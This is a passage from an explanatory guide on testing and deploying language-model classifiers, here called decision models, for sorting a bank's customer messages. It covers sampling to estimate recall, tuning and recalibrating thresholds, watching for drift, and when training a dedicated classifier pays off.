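The bank can reduce the work by sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately. Suppose Jev flags 400 of 10,000 messages. A clerk checks 200 of the flagged messages and finds 160 real refund requests, which suggests 320 among all 400. The clerk also checks 600 of the other 9,600 and finds 5 requests that Jev missed, which suggests 80 missed in total. The estimated recall is 320/(320 + 80), or 80%, from 800 labels. But the estimate depends heavily on those 5 messages. With 2 misses in the sample it would be 91%, and with 10 it would be 67%. The bank can make the estimate steadier by checking more of the messages just below the threshold, where most of the misses are likely to be, as long as it weights each group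 by its true size.

Many published tests are too small to detect small differences in performance. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, tested six decision models on 100 logs of an apartment-leasing chatbot, which people had labelled according to whether something went wrong. Even if something had gone wrong in half of the logs, a recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Sharma and colleagues used 500 cases for their main questions, which gives an accuracy near 50% a margin of error of 4.4 points.

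### Setting the threshold and recalibrating

Many developers leave the threshold at 0.5. In an example from Husain and Saha, a model that scores every faulty log 0.40 and every good one 0.10 separates them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the faulty ones. Zinner saw this happen when he asked models whether a rule and some facts were enough to determine an answer. Clef Flash ranked the cases best, but it scored all 120 answerable ones below 0.5.

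Husain and Saha decided in advance that a useful model needs at least 80% precision and 80% recall. Models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Liquid AI could meet this standard at some threshold, but Jev, Clef Flash and Liquid's smaller model couldn't meet it at any threshold. Husain and Saha recommend choosing the threshold by cross-validation.

Deußer and colleagues measured how much tuning helps. They chose thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples and applied them to new ones:

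| Task | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at the tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair clauses in terms of service | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 28 emotions, several at once | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Void clauses in German contracts | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Tuning helps most when a request includes many labels and few of them apply. Jev answers each question separately, so it can't take into account that a comment rarely expresses more than one or two of 28 emotions. It gave the labels in such requests an average probability of 0.21, when only 4% applied. On the German contracts, it didn't separate void clauses from valid ones well enough for any threshold to help.

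If the costs vary, as they did with Elkan's card payments, the bank needs to correct the probabilities themselves. Islam did this with a single temperature, which lowered the calibration error from 0.092 to 0.059 when fitted on 50 labelled messages and to 0.058 when fitted on 400. With a threshold that kept automatic answers 95% correct, 58% to 60% of the messages no longer needed a person. Sharma and colleagues found that the same model could be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, so each question needs its own correction.

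### Watching for change

The mix of messages changes over time. Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after a service outage, and they simulated such changes by resampling their test data. Moderate changes did little harm. On financial sentiment, the error rate among answers Jev was confident enough to give automatically rose from 20.5% to 20.9%. Jev's errors under normal conditions were the bigger problem, since DeBERTa's rate was 7.9%. The simulation changed only how common each class was, but real customers may also start writing about things that no class covers.

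The model can also change. Jev had moved from version 1.13 to 1.14 by October, and a threshold that suits one version may not suit the next. Developers can ask for a fixed version and regularly run a small set of test messages. Sharma and colleagues ran 200 items at the start of each session and compared the results with earlier ones. Some differences are normal. When Iqbal and colleagues sent Jev the same 500 messages four times, up to 3.6% of its answers changed, which would be about seven in a set of 200. Many more changes than that would be a reason to test the thresholds again.

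### When to train a classifier instead

Training a classifier makes most sense when the classes are stable, there are many messages, and the right answer depends on somebody's particular judgement, as with hate speech. Jev costs almost nothing, so the savings come from making fewer mistakes.

Suppose a trained classifier makes three fewer mistakes per hundred messages than Jev, and each mistake costs the bank 50p of a clerk's time. With 10,000 messages a month, the classifier saves £150 a month. Labelling 5,000 examples at 20 seconds each takes about 28 hours, or £420 at £15 an hour, so the bank recovers the cost of labelling in three months. With 1,000 messages a month, recovering the cost would take more than two years. By then the customers may have changed enough to wipe out a small gain, as Hand found with bank loans.

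When a question has only a few classes, testing Jev properly may take nearly as many labels as training a competing model. The adapted Qwen model needed at most 100 labels to beat Jev on hate speech and financial sentiment, and Iqbal and colleagues ran their local models on a single graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The bank would have to keep the training examples separate from the test set.

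Sometimes a company's existing method works better than a decision model. Zinner's newsletter, Future Shock, uses a few hand-written scoring rules to pick out important news. On 169 old stories, of which 59 were important, the rules ranked 50 of the important ones in the top half, while Jev ranked 39 there and random order would have ranked about 30. The labels came from the newsletter's own past choices, which probably favoured its rules, but replacing the rules with Jev would still have made little sense.

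Training a classifier isn't worthwhile for a question that a company will ask only once, for classes that change every few weeks, or when the class names alone are clear enough, as they were for the 150 kinds of assistant request. A bank that starts with Jev and refers uncertain messages to clerks collects labels, but only for messages on which Jev was unsure. The bank should therefore have the clerks label a random sample of the other messages too before it trains a classifier.
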